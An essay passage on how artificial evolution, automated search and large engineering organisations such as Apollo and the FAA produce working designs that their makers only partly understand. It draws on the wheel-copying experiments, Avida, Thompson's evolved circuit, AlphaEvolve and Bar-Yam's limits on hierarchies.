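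Osiurak's team rebuilt the wheel and wrote new tests of 24 questions, each with four possible answers, none of which was "no difference". They also tested a control group who had never used the wheel. This time understanding increased along the chains as the wheels got faster.

The Lyon result weakens the claim that people learned nothing about the wheel. It does not show that they needed to understand the wheel to improve it, because later students saw better wheels and could have learned from them. To separate cause from effect, an experimenter would have to vary people's understanding while keeping the settings they inherit the same. The use of written theories in Lille came close to such a test and did not speed up improvement, but few of the theories were complete.

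In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), Högberg, Lombard and colleagues repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 participants. They removed the "no difference" option from the original ten questions and added two conditions, one in which the experimenter asked participants to explain their reasoning aloud and another in which participants passed on their two best settings instead of their last two. The general trend matched the results from Lille and Lyon, and by the fourth person wheels came close to the maximum speed under all conditions. Participants often did worse on their first trial than the person before them, apparently because they wanted to explore for themselves. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the experiment measures what people do but reveals little about how they think, and that it cannot separate copying from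 causal reasoning because the two are too closely connected.

Other work suggests that people reason while they copy. The title of one brain-imaging study gives its main result, *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach how to make tools*, though activity in a brain region does not show that copying depends on it. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, another experiment by Osiurak and colleagues, gave people only partial or degraded information about earlier designs. The results support the idea that people can repair a poor copy by working out what a good design would look like. If so, copying errors do less damage than they do in a genome, where nothing works out what the damaged part was for.

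The results of copying also depend on whom people copy and how well. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* covers similar experiments with paper aeroplanes, stone hand-axes and baskets. Improvements accumulate more readily when people can teach or talk, and in groups that are larger or only partly connected. According to the review, which accepts the Lille result, selective copying of successful solutions is enough for improvements to accumulate.

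The wheel experiments show that a group can improve a device well beyond what its members can explain. They do not show that a group can do this with no understanding, because rough intuitions about which settings were worth trying narrowed the search from the start.

### What makers know about what they make

Field evidence supports the same conclusion. The Hadza of northern Tanzania hunt with powerful bows, whose makers must balance conflicting qualities. A thicker bow, for instance, shoots harder but breaks more easily if the archer draws it as far as a thinner one. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood reported in 2021 that Hadza bow-makers understood some of the mechanical trade-offs in their bows but not others. Boyd also worked on the Lille wheel study. The bow-makers made working bows and relied on them for food, so their partial understanding is harder to dismiss than that of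 students who had first seen an unfamiliar wheel half an hour earlier.

Asking makers whether they understand a device would be a poor way to find out. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. They then explained in writing, step by step, how some of the devices worked, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell because, in trying to explain the devices, they found gaps in their understanding that they had not noticed. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People were much better at judging whether they knew how to follow a procedure, such as a recipe.

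A builder may need to know only the procedure. A person can correctly follow every step for making a lock and still be unable to explain why a particular pin must be a certain length. Makers also sincerely report more understanding than they have, which makes design look more dependent on understanding than it is.

AI tools now let people produce working software without following each step themselves. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a code library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. That half were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without it. The assistant let people finish without understanding their code, though some who asked it for explanations still learned well.

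### From minutes to years

The slider tasks took minutes, but even years would let a designer manage surprisingly little extra coupling with the same method. Five working years, or about 10,000 hours, is 60,000 times as long as ten minutes. If each coupled variable multiplies the time by 2.85, that is enough for only ten or eleven more variables. Practice does not help much either. Grogan and de Weck's participants took about half as long on their last task as on their first, which makes up for less than one extra coupled variable.

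Large projects involve far more variables than that, so engineers cannot complete them by unaided trial and error on fully coupled problems. They must use other means, such as equations, computer models, inherited designs and dividing the problem to reduce coupling. The slider experiments deliberately removed nearly all of these, so they show why such methods are necessary but not how much complexity those methods can handle. Grogan and de Weck point out that most real problems are only partly coupled and that prior knowledge makes them easier, while nonlinear effects make them harder.

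Small tasks may also misrepresent how people work together on a project. An engine-design experiment reproduced only some of the communication patterns found at NASA's Mission Design Laboratory, where engineers plan spacecraft. Using similar people or a similar task did not guarantee a match, because behaviour depended on the combination of people, task and setting.

The wheel is unusually easy to test. A run takes under half a minute, the result is a single number, and a bad setting does no harm. A bow-maker may wait weeks to learn whether a bow lasts, and the builders of a large bridge cannot put up 25 bridges and keep the best. Improvement by copying needs many trials, and someone must survive the failures, so the wheel experiments apply better to bows than to bridges.

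*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who copy a technique without knowing why it works may do well until the usual materials run out or the tool has to do a new job. They then need to know which features they can change. The Lille and Gothenburg experiments kept the track and weights the same throughout each chain. An experimenter could test the argument by changing the weights halfway through a chain and seeing whether the people who understood the old wheel were quicker to improve the new one.

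## Experiments with artificial evolution and automated design

The students in the wheel experiments chose every new setting themselves. In other experiments, a computer produces the variants and keeps the better ones, but people still decide what counts as success, what parts the search starts with and when it stops. Those decisions explain much more of the result in some experiments than in others.

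### Digital organisms

In 2003, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues reported an experiment in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* using Avida, a software world in which short programs copy themselves and compete for processing time. Each program is a loop of instructions chosen from 26 possible instructions. When a program copies itself, each instruction has a 1 in 400 chance of changing into a different one, and the copy has a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. Every new program replaces its parent or a neighbour, so the population stays at 3,600 and programs that copy themselves faster spread.

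A program ran faster if it performed any of nine logic functions on numbers from its surroundings. The simplest function doubled its speed. The hardest, called EQU, multiplied its speed by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a one wherever they agree. The instruction set contained only one logic operation, and EQU requires at least five uses of it, plus other instructions to move the numbers around. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions.

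The ancestor could copy itself but could not perform any of the functions. After about 16,000 generations, 23 of 50 populations had evolved EQU. The researchers then ran another 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward, and none of them evolved it. These populations tried about a billion programs in total, whereas the first 50 had one success per roughly 27 million programs. We would expect this from Silva's calculation, in which a search becomes hopeless if the score changes only when many choices are right at once.

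Lenski and colleagues traced one successful population mutation by mutation. The first program in it to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Yet it differed from its parent by a single instruction, and most of the 35 were already in use for simpler functions.

The parent had just lost one of the simplest functions through a mutation that cut its fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever had its exact genome. When the researchers reversed that mutation in its successful offspring, the offspring lost EQU. In 3 of the 23 populations, EQU depended in this way on a harmful mutation one step earlier. Selection can therefore cross a valley in the fitness landscape, at least when mutations are frequent. In Avida, a particular change to a particular instruction happens about once in 10,000 copies, compared with once in 100 million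 births in the earlier example of a valley that a small population could not cross.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions that EQU could build on. They replied that this is exactly what evolutionary theory requires, which is a good answer for biology. On the question of what the builders contributed, though, Dembski and Marks are right that the graded rewards are a large part of the explanation, because EQU did not evolve without them.

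The rewards, though, specified only what each function must output, not which instructions would produce it, whereas Dawkins's program contained the answer. No particular step was necessary. The researchers tried 36 other reward schemes, each of which left out one or two of the simpler functions, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. The successful programs used 17 to 43 essential instructions, in many different arrangements.

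The researchers wrote the self-copying ancestor by hand, so the experiment starts above von Neumann's threshold and does not help explain how anything reaches it.

### Thompson's circuit

Avida's programmers specified everything in its world. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, instead ran an evolutionary search on a physical chip, so the search could also use properties that nobody had specified. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of 64 × 64 cells that a computer can set up as different logic gates with different connections. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the grid, which takes 1,800 bits to configure. The search tried about 250,000 of the roughly 10⁵⁴² possible configurations.

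The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by producing a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Many people thought this was impossible. The task is easy with a clock, but the circuit had none, and each cell responds in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times too fast for the tones.

Thompson began with 50 random configurations. The computer loaded each onto the chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. Each new generation contained the best configuration from the last, unchanged, and 49 made by mixing and mutating configurations, with the better ones used more often. After 220 generations the best circuit roughly copied its input to its output. By generation 1,400 its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. Thompson says the waveforms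 at generation 2,550 would look absurd to a digital designer. The last visible faults disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else.

To find out which cells mattered, he then fixed as many as possible at constant values without spoiling the circuit's behaviour, leaving only 32 unfixed. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, but fixing them made the circuit worse. One of them sent its output nowhere, and fixing it almost ruined the circuit.

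Later analysis partly explained this. The puzzling cells lie on or next to the paths of signals whose timing is critical, and changing the delays on those paths in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells. The analysis also explained how the circuit turns a small difference in timing into a clean output.

The analysts could not explain how the circuit measures time. Whenever the input goes high, the whole circuit settles into a fixed state within about 20 billionths of a second and shows no further activity. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after the input drops, the output correctly reflects how long the input was high. Something in the silicon must record that time, perhaps a stray electrical charge that builds up slowly. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate components behaved the same way. Even so, the analysts could show that the circuit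 resets itself on every cycle of the tone. This makes slow, hidden faults, one of an engineer's main worries, very unlikely.

Thompson mainly contributed the test, which was harder to design than it looks. His first version checked only whether the output was above or below the usual threshold for a logical one, and it failed. The version that worked gave credit for very small improvements. He also had to calibrate it so that a circuit that just connected its input to its output scored zero, because otherwise the search got stuck on that circuit. But he gave no guidance on how to tell the tones apart and did not require the circuit to consist of modules.

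Thompson points out that human designers have to break a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts interact, because they could never solve the equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. Simon gives designers the same advice, but the circuit shows that a system can work without being built this way. The drawback of evolving the circuit without these restrictions was that it worked perfectly only within the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, the best configuration lost about 7% of its score, and it took another 100 generations to get back to perfect performance.

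### Antennas and radio chips

A search can instead test its candidates in a simulator, but people must first understand what they are simulating well enough to write one. Linden, Hornby and colleagues used a simulator to evolve an antenna for Space Technology 5, a NASA mission of three small satellites launched on 22 March 2006. The team describes the antenna as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

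The engineers chose in advance a type of antenna made of bent wire and, for the first version, required four identical arms. The search built one arm step by step, either adding a length of wire or turning in a new direction. The score combined how well the antenna matched the radio's circuits with how evenly it covered the required directions. While the first antenna was in testing, the mission moved to a lower orbit, where an antenna with four identical arms would have had a blind spot directly overhead. The engineers switched to a single arm without branches, adjusted the scoring, and had a new antenna in less than a month.

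The mission had also hired a contractor to design an antenna conventionally. On a model of the satellite, two of the contractor's antennas reached an efficiency of 38%, one of them paired with an evolved antenna reached 80%, and two evolved antennas reached 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months and the contractor's about five. These comparisons come from the team that evolved the antenna, but tests in a chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center confirmed that it met the mission's requirements. The engineers' choices probably contributed more to this result than Thompson's did to his circuit. They had picked a type of antenna that they expected to work, and when the requirements changed, they worked out for themselves that the type had to change. But they did not know what shape the wire should have, and an engineer would be unlikely to draw the odd, crooked shape that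 evolved.

In December 2024, Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published an automated method for designing the metal structures that carry and shape high-frequency signals on radio chips. Designers normally start from a few regular shapes, such as coils and straight lines, and adjust their dimensions. The new method can put metal or leave a gap in each square of a grid, and a grid of only 20 × 20 squares allows about 10¹²⁰ patterns. Simulating each candidate would be too slow, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict the simulation results, which lets a search find a design in minutes.

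The chip patterns look random. Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand them, although they can work better than conventional designs. His group built and measured some of the chips itself, so the evidence on performance comes from the designers. He also warned that the method produces some faulty designs, which people still have to correct.

These structures are less difficult to understand than Thompson's circuit, for which even simulation failed. Their physics is well known, and a simulator can calculate what any given pattern will do. But engineers still lack a simple explanation of why a pattern behaves as it does, one that would let them sketch the next pattern by hand.

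### Why artificial worlds stop producing new complexity

All of these searches stopped once they had met their target. Artificial-life researchers have long hoped for a world that keeps producing new and more complex things, as life on Earth has. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) cites evidence that "evolutionary activity", a measure of how many new components arise and persist, has accelerated over the history of life, and reports that no artificial-life model had yet shown such an acceleration. Alastair Channon has argued that his simulation Geb passes a test based on the same measure. Even if he is right, new components can keep replacing old ones without the organisms becoming more complex.

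Miconi thinks the problem is that selection can hold complexity down as well as raise it. He gives three conditions for the maximum complexity in a population to keep rising:

1. The system must be able to produce successful designs of any complexity.
2. The search must not impose an upper limit on complexity.
3. At any time, more of the possible changes must lead to successful designs that are at least as complex as the current maximum than to designs that would drive their own parents out.

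The third condition applies only to selection. Suppose that 30 of the possible mutations to the most complex program in a population would produce a successful program at least as complex, and 50 would produce a simple program that copies itself fast enough to crowd out its parent. The population will then usually lose its most complex programs before anything more complex can evolve from them. Random search avoids this problem because it doesn't build on existing designs, but it finds complex working designs so rarely that this hardly helps. Competitors that keep changing can also cause this kind of loss, by making a moderately complex design useless before anything can build on it.

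The Avida experiment fits this account, because the researchers' choice of rewards explains both why complexity grew and where it had to stop. When the researchers rewarded only EQU, the programs tended to become shorter and copy faster, which took them further from performing it. When the researchers rewarded all nine functions, complexity rose, but a program that performed all nine gained no further reward by performing a tenth.

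Other simulations suggest that whether complexity rises or falls depends on the circumstances. In *How evolution guides complexity*, Yaeger (2009) measured the complexity of activity in the simulated brains of creatures in an artificial ecosystem, and concluded that evolution always guides complexity but not always in the same direction. Complexity can grow even when a simpler solution would be fitter. In simulations with Aevol, a program that models bacterial genomes, some lineages solved a simple problem with one gene. Others kept acquiring genes but never became as fit, and their final fitness was typically 10 to 100 times lower.

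Researchers on open-ended evolution have mostly tried to remove the fixed target. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed rewarding a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. In their simulated maze with dead ends near the exit, a search that rewarded closeness to the exit succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, while one that rewarded reaching new places succeeded in 39. In 2019, Lehman and Stanley worked with Rui Wang and Jeff Clune on POET, a system in which obstacle courses evolve along with the simulated robots that have to cross them, so new problems keep appearing as the robots solve the old ones.

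Both ideas help a search get past points where it would otherwise get stuck, but they don't obviously satisfy Miconi's first condition. A maze has a limited number of places to reach, and the original POET built its courses from a few kinds of obstacle, such as gaps and stumps. The limit on complexity now seems to come from the available parts instead of the test.

### Search guided by language models

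AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, starts with much richer parts. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of computer programs, each encoding a possible solution to a problem. A language model rewrites parts of some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only correct programs with high scores go back into the population. The system may also keep several populations partly separate, or keep the best program of each of many kinds, which is close to Lehman and Stanley's idea of rewarding difference.

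Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported these gains in 2025:

| Problem | Result | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 48 multiplications instead of 49 | Anyone |
| Fitting equal spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions | 593 spheres instead of 592 | Anyone |
| Assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of computing capacity on average | Google |
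| A routine used in training Google's Gemini models | 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1% | Google |

The new method saves only one multiplication, but the previous method for such matrices went back to work by Volker Strassen in 1969. Anyone can verify the new method by multiplying out the formulas. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon published a version that also needs 48 multiplications but no complex numbers. Outsiders have no comparable way to check the gains in Google's own data centres.

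Mutations in Avida and in Thompson's experiment were random, so all the information about good designs came from the test. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human-written code and mathematics and can avoid most changes that would obviously fail, so it adds a good deal of design to the selection. Novikov and colleagues got worse results when they removed the evolutionary loop, and also when they used only a small language model, so neither selection nor what the model had learned explains the results alone.

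Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes one whose code is openly available. In its developers' own comparison, it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites several more, including EvoX, a March 2026 system for "meta-evolution", in which the search method evolves as well as the programs. If results like these hold up, the approach doesn't depend on one company's software, though all these systems rely on language models trained on human work.

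Automated design still requires considerable human work. Ashby saw that his intelligence-amplifier would need someone to say what counts as a solution, and this has proved hard even for experts. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that specialists who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often learned what they had failed to specify only by looking at early results. Nobody had to know how to multiply the matrices in 48 steps, but people still needed to know enough about the problem to specify it. After AlphaEvolve solves a problem, a person has to choose the next one and write a new evaluator for it.

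## Apollo and other large engineering projects

The Apollo programme, which first landed people on the Moon in July 1969, had to solve many thousands of problems whose solutions had to fit together, whereas AlphaEvolve works on one well-specified problem at a time. Nobody who worked on Apollo understood all of it. Apollo is probably the most famous success of deliberate design, so it matters how much of the result its designers predicted.

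### The size of Apollo

The usual figure for Apollo's workforce is 400,000. A NASA spokesperson quoted in ClearanceJobs' *How Government Contractors Helped Send a Man to the Moon* (2019) counted 33,200 federal employees and 377,000 contractors in the mid-1960s. Apollo Explorer's copy of *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, a NASA history, puts the peak at 390,000 people in industry, 33,000 at NASA's centres and 10,000 in universities. But these totals cover all of NASA's work, including satellites and planetary probes, so fewer people worked on Apollo itself. The total had fallen by 190,000 by the year of the landing.

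Most of the people who worked on Apollo were new to the work. NASA's contractors employed 36,500 people on it in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. They worked at some 20,000 firms. In 1973, NASA reported to Congress that Apollo had cost $25.4 billion.

Popular accounts often put the number of parts in the Saturn V, the rocket that carried the astronauts, at three million. *Saturn V rockets*, a page from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, gives only "well over a million". As with the mechanical watch, the total depends on what counts as a part.

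### Interfaces and changes

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) why adding people can slow a project down. If everyone on a project of *n* people has to coordinate with everyone else, there are

n(n − 1)/2

pairs of people who need to talk. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 1,000 people form 499,500. For 400,000 people the number is about 80 billion. Newcomers also need teaching, which takes up the time of people who already know the work. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

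A strict hierarchy needs far fewer links. Everyone except the head has one superior, so 400,000 people have 399,999 links. But two engineers in different divisions have to pass a question up to a manager above both of them. NASA reduced this problem by limiting how much the divisions needed to know about one another.

George Low, who managed the development of the Apollo spacecraft from 1967, writes in *What Made Apollo a Success?* that one of his rules was to keep the connections between complex pieces of hardware few and simple. The rule deliberately created what Simon called near-decomposability. Only about 100 wires joined the Saturn rocket to the spacecraft, and most of them served the system that detected emergencies. Low thought one person could fully understand a connection of that size and work out what a change on either side would do. He guessed that ten times as many wires would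 have needed at least a hundred times as many people, which is roughly how Brooks's formula grows.

An interface control document recorded what the teams on each side of a connection could rely on, such as dimensions, voltages and signals. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the launch site in Florida, describes how NASA approved one. Representatives of different NASA centres first agreed on the technical content. A change board then asked groups at the launch site whether the proposal would harm their work, what any modifications would cost and when they needed them. The board told the other centres to go ahead only after that. A backlog of unapproved documents built up, and with each one there was a risk that two pieces of hardware might not fit together.

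NASA also used configuration control, which meant keeping an exact record of the approved design and allowing no changes without permission. Panels handled minor changes, and a board handled the rest. NASA records that the spacecraft's board met 90 times between June 1967 and July 1969 and approved 1,341 of the 1,697 changes it considered. This period began a few months after a fire during a ground test killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts. Engineers also had to defend their designs in formal reviews before manufacture and again before flight.

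No single organisation was responsible for understanding all of Apollo. NASA headquarters wanted General Electric to help integrate the programme, but the field centres and the rocket's contractors objected. According to American Spacecraft's *Apollo Integration*, General Electric ended up as a consultant and data processor, and headquarters relied on a review board to help integrate the programme.

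### Where prediction failed

These methods help only if people can predict what a part will do, which they could not do for the F-1, the Saturn V's first-stage engine.

The F-1 engine burned kerosene and liquid oxygen, sprayed into the combustion chamber by an injector, a metal plate about a metre across with rings of small holes. In some tests the pressure in the chamber began to oscillate violently, typically about 500 times a second. *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) reports that this happened spontaneously in 20 of the first 44 full-scale injector tests. The swings were larger than the average pressure and burned the face of the injector every time.

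In October 1962 NASA and Rocketdyne, the engine's maker, began an all-out effort called Project First. Over four years they ran about 2,000 of the roughly 3,200 full-scale tests in the engine's development. They tried 14 patterns of injector holes and 15 arrangements of baffles, metal dividers that split the injector's face into compartments. To check that an engine would recover from a disturbance, they set off a small bomb inside it while it was running and measured how quickly the oscillation died away.

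The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* puts the number of injector designs at 210, which is 14 multiplied by 15. But the list in Oefelein and Yang contains about thirty combinations of pattern and baffle, and about two thirds of the tests used a single one of them. So the engineers settled on a promising type fairly early and spent most of their effort adjusting details such as the size of the holes, rather than working through every possibility.

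Most of this was selection, since the engineers often kept a change because it worked, not because they could have predicted that it would. Theory and smaller experiments helped them choose the variants. Tests on a smaller engine, the H-1, showed that larger fuel holes could make combustion more stable, and a chamber with transparent walls let researchers watch the flame. Oefelein and Yang later proposed that larger holes help because they make larger drops of fuel, which burn further from the plate, where the oxygen is more evenly spread. But even in 1993 they considered the records of full-scale tests the best source of information for designing such an engine.

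Rocketdyne could fire one engine by itself about 500 times a year, but nobody could fire a whole Saturn V that often. Engineers had traditionally launched a new rocket with a working first stage and dummy upper stages, then added working upper stages on later flights. In autumn 1963 George Mueller, NASA's new head of human spaceflight, decided that this would take too long and ordered "all-up" testing, in which the first flight would use all three working stages. In his chapter of the history on Apollo Explorer, Wernher von Braun, whose team had developed the Saturn rockets, recalled the proposal as startling because experience had taught his engineers to change one major thing at a time.

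The first Saturn V flight, in November 1967, went almost perfectly. On the second, in April 1968, two engines of the second stage shut down. The first failed because one of its fuel lines vibrated until it broke. The line had survived ground tests because air condensed on the cold metal and damped the vibration, but there was hardly any air at the altitude where the second stage fired. The control system then sent a command to close a valve on the failed engine, but crossed wires carried it to a healthy engine and shut that down too. Tests of separate parts had not revealed either fault. NASA traced and fixed both, and the third Saturn V carried a crew around the Moon that December.

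Another unexpected interaction appeared during the first landing, in July 1969. As Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin descended, the computer in their lander raised an alarm five times because it had run out of room for new jobs. The cause was the rendezvous radar, which they had left on in case they had to return early to the spacecraft in orbit. The radar and the computer used reference signals from two different power supplies. The signals had the same frequency, but nothing kept them in step, and in certain switch positions the computer read the mismatch as constant movement of the radar's antenna. Counting these false movements took roughly 15% of the computer's time, more than the landing programs could spare. Don Eyles, who wrote part of the landing software, later traced the fault to an interface control document that required the signals to have the same frequency but not to be in step.

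The computer kept working because its programmers had prepared for overloads without knowing what would cause them. It restarted almost instantly, resumed steering and engine control, and dropped less urgent jobs such as updating the display. This one response could handle many different faults. The flight controllers had also rehearsed. About two weeks earlier, they had called off a simulated landing because of a similar alarm, although the landing could have continued. An engineer named Jack Garman then wrote out a list of alarms and what to do about each. During the real landing, he and his colleagues used the list to quickly tell the crew to carry on.

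### The Advanced Automation System

In the early 1980s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, set out to replace computers from the 1960s and equipment that used vacuum tubes. The main part of the plan was the Advanced Automation System, which was meant to give controllers across the country new workstations and software. The FAA chose IBM as the main contractor in 1988. In 1994 it cancelled parts of the system and cut back the rest.

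By then, according to the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, the estimated cost had risen from $2.5 billion to $7.6 billion, and the project was heading for delays of eight years or more. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the FAA had spent about $2.6 billion and wasted about $1.5 billion of it. The General Accounting Office blamed the FAA for underestimating the technical complexity and the resources needed, supervising its contractors poorly and failing to control changes to the requirements.

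Some of the requirements were extreme, such as a limit of about three seconds of downtime a year. The system also had to replace the old one without interrupting air traffic control. The Saturn V, by contrast, did not have to replace a Moon rocket already in use.

Changing requirements alone cannot explain why some large projects fail, because Apollo succeeded even though its spacecraft board approved more than a thousand changes in the two years before the landing. Apollo may have succeeded because someone had to work out the effects of each change before the board would accept it. This is possible only if the effects do not spread too far.

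### Bar-Yam's limit on hierarchies

The physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam (2006), in *Complex Engineered Systems*, thinks failures like the FAA's have a deeper cause than poor management. He extends Ashby's law of requisite variety to organisations. He measures a person's variety as the logarithm of the number of different actions they can take in a given time. Someone with eight possible actions has a variety of log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

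If 100 such people act independently, their combined variety is 300 bits, but each action involves only one person. If they all act in step, they can do something that needs 100 people, such as hauling a very heavy load, but as a group they again have only 3 bits of variety. In ten groups of ten, they have 30 bits at a scale of ten people. In general, if D(k) is the combined variety of all the groups with exactly *k* members, *N* is the number of people and *v* is the variety of each person, then

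Σ k D(k) = Nv.

An organisation can therefore gain variety at one scale only by giving it up at another.

Bar-Yam then asks who keeps each group in step. If a manager does this by choosing the group's action, the group's variety cannot exceed the manager's. With *C* managers, the combined variety of all actions that involve two or more people is at most

Cv.

The ten groups of ten need 30 bits, which ten managers can just supply, but a single manager could supply only 3. If the groups also have to fit in with one another, the managers at the next level up have to coordinate them. At the top, one person handles all coordination between the largest divisions, so that coordination cannot have more variety than that person has.

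A hierarchy therefore works well when the whole organisation does something simple on a large scale, or when its members hardly need to coordinate. It fails when many people must do different things that all depend on one another. Bar-Yam applies this to engineering because planners usually divide a large system into parts, divide those again, and give someone at each level the job of specifying how the parts fit together. As the parts interact more, these specifications take up more of the effort, until they are too much for the person responsible. In *Making Things Work*, Bar-Yam (2004) adds that putting someone in charge then often makes things worse, because no one person can understand the system well enough.

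Bar-Yam (2003), in *When systems engineering fails*, recommends either keeping conventional projects fairly simple or letting competing teams try out variants in real use. In air traffic control, for example, a small team might install new equipment in one place while the old equipment continued to run beside it. If the new equipment worked better, other controllers would adopt it, and the old equipment would handle less and less of the traffic until somebody removed it. Different parts of the country could use different versions at the same time. Bar-Yam does not want to abandon planning altogether, and the teams could still design their own components in the usual way.

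The mathematics is sound under its assumptions, but it does not settle how complex a planned system can be. Variety is measured per unit of time. A controller has seconds to respond to two aircraft on a collision course, but a design team has years, and over two years even a board that only answers yes or no can settle 1,697 questions. The limit also assumes that all coordination passes through managers. Bar-Yam notes that people lower down can coordinate much more by dealing with each other directly, as Apollo's interface panels let them do. Shared rules help too, since drivers who all keep to the same side of the road avoid one another without a manager directing them. Most importantly for builders, Bar-Yam's limit, like Ashby's original law, applies to what an organisation does, not to what its products can do.

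### Whether Apollo had an easier task

Bar-Yam argues that Apollo succeeded because its task, despite appearances, was simpler than air traffic control. It rested on well-understood physics, and everyone knew what counted as success. Air traffic control has to keep every pair of aircraft apart while many take off and land within a short time, with almost no tolerance for failure.

Norman and Kuras, in *Engineering Complex Systems*, give four conditions that planned engineering needs:

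- People know the desired outcome in advance and it is unambiguous.
- A single manager can allocate resources.
- Changes go through central control.
- Managers can move money, people and time to wherever a problem appears.

Apollo came close to meeting all four. Norman and Kuras contrast such projects with the US Air Force's Air and Space Operations Center, which plans and monitors air operations. It has more than 80 elements, many of which belong to other organisations with other customers. The office responsible for the centre could draw up an overall design, but had no power to make the owners follow it. Norman and Kuras describe the result as "an opportunistic aggregation, not a design".

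A simple goal and known physics were not enough, though. The Soviet Union also tried to reach the Moon, but its N1 rocket failed in all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972, each time before the first stage had finished its work. That stage had 30 engines, and its builders never fired the whole stage on the ground before a launch. The Soviet programme also had less money than NASA, and its leading rocket designers were bitter rivals. This comparison suggests that Apollo's ground tests and budget mattered a great deal, although the two programmes differed in too many ways to say how much each factor contributed.

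The F-1 is also hard to fit into Bar-Yam's account, because this part of the task was not simple. Combustion in the engine was strongly coupled and poorly understood. Engineers could manage the difficulty because it stayed inside one engine, which they could test repeatedly without involving the rest of the rocket. The programme used design to divide the whole into parts, and selection within a part where design failed. Competition may also have helped. According to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*, NASA's leaders generally welcomed it between the agency's scientists, engineers and contractors because it brought disagreements into the open.

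Later events in air traffic control only partly support Bar-Yam. The FAA split the work of the cancelled system into smaller projects. One of them replaced the main computers for controlling high-altitude flights, and the FAA finished installing the new ones in 2015, about four years late and several hundred million dollars over budget. The project had a central plan and a single main contractor, so central planning could handle this part of the task. However, it succeeded only after the FAA had made the project smaller, which was the first of Bar-Yam's two recommendations. Nobody has replaced a whole air traffic control system by his second method, so its advantage there is untested.

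He also cites a 1994 survey by the Standish Group, a consulting firm, in which fewer than a fifth of large software projects met their goals on time and within budget, and about 30% of projects were abandoned. Later researchers have criticised how the survey chose its projects. Even if the numbers are right, they don't show that complexity caused the failures, because unrealistic budgets would produce the same result.

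### Krakauer's critique of the grand project

In *Emergent Engineering*, Krakauer (2019) asks why societies that could reach the Moon have done so badly at stabilising economies and curing disease. Krakauer, who heads the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, blames the misuse of methods that worked for machines. Engineers choose reliable components, remove noise and keep a system within a range where its behaviour is predictable, but cells, people and firms often fail at individual tasks and adapt to any intervention. Research for the "war on cancer", which President Nixon declared in 1971, has cost about $100 billion. Krakauer credits biomedical engineering with modest increases in life expectancy, and attributes larger increases to changes in behaviour and better screening.

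He would prefer engineers to work with this adaptability. A vaccine contains very little of what makes a person immune, but it provokes the immune system to produce the rest. An auctioneer does not need to know what anything is worth, because the rules of the auction lead bidders to reveal it. People with brain implants can regain lost abilities partly because the brain learns to use the implant. In each case, a fairly simple product achieves something complicated by acting on a system that is already complex, much like the stoker in Ashby's factory.

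Krakauer's examples combine two problems. Apollo's engineers built something new, whereas economic policy and cancer treatment try to control things that nobody designed. Failure to control such things is little evidence about the largest system people can build, but it is some evidence about what may happen once they build a system that adapts, because controlling that system could be more like running an economy than flying a Saturn V.

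### Processor chips and the Linux kernel

Modern chips have far more parts than anything in Apollo. Apple's M3 Ultra, a desktop computer processor released in March 2025, has 184 billion transistors. A person specifying one transistor every second without a break would need about 5,800 years to specify them all.

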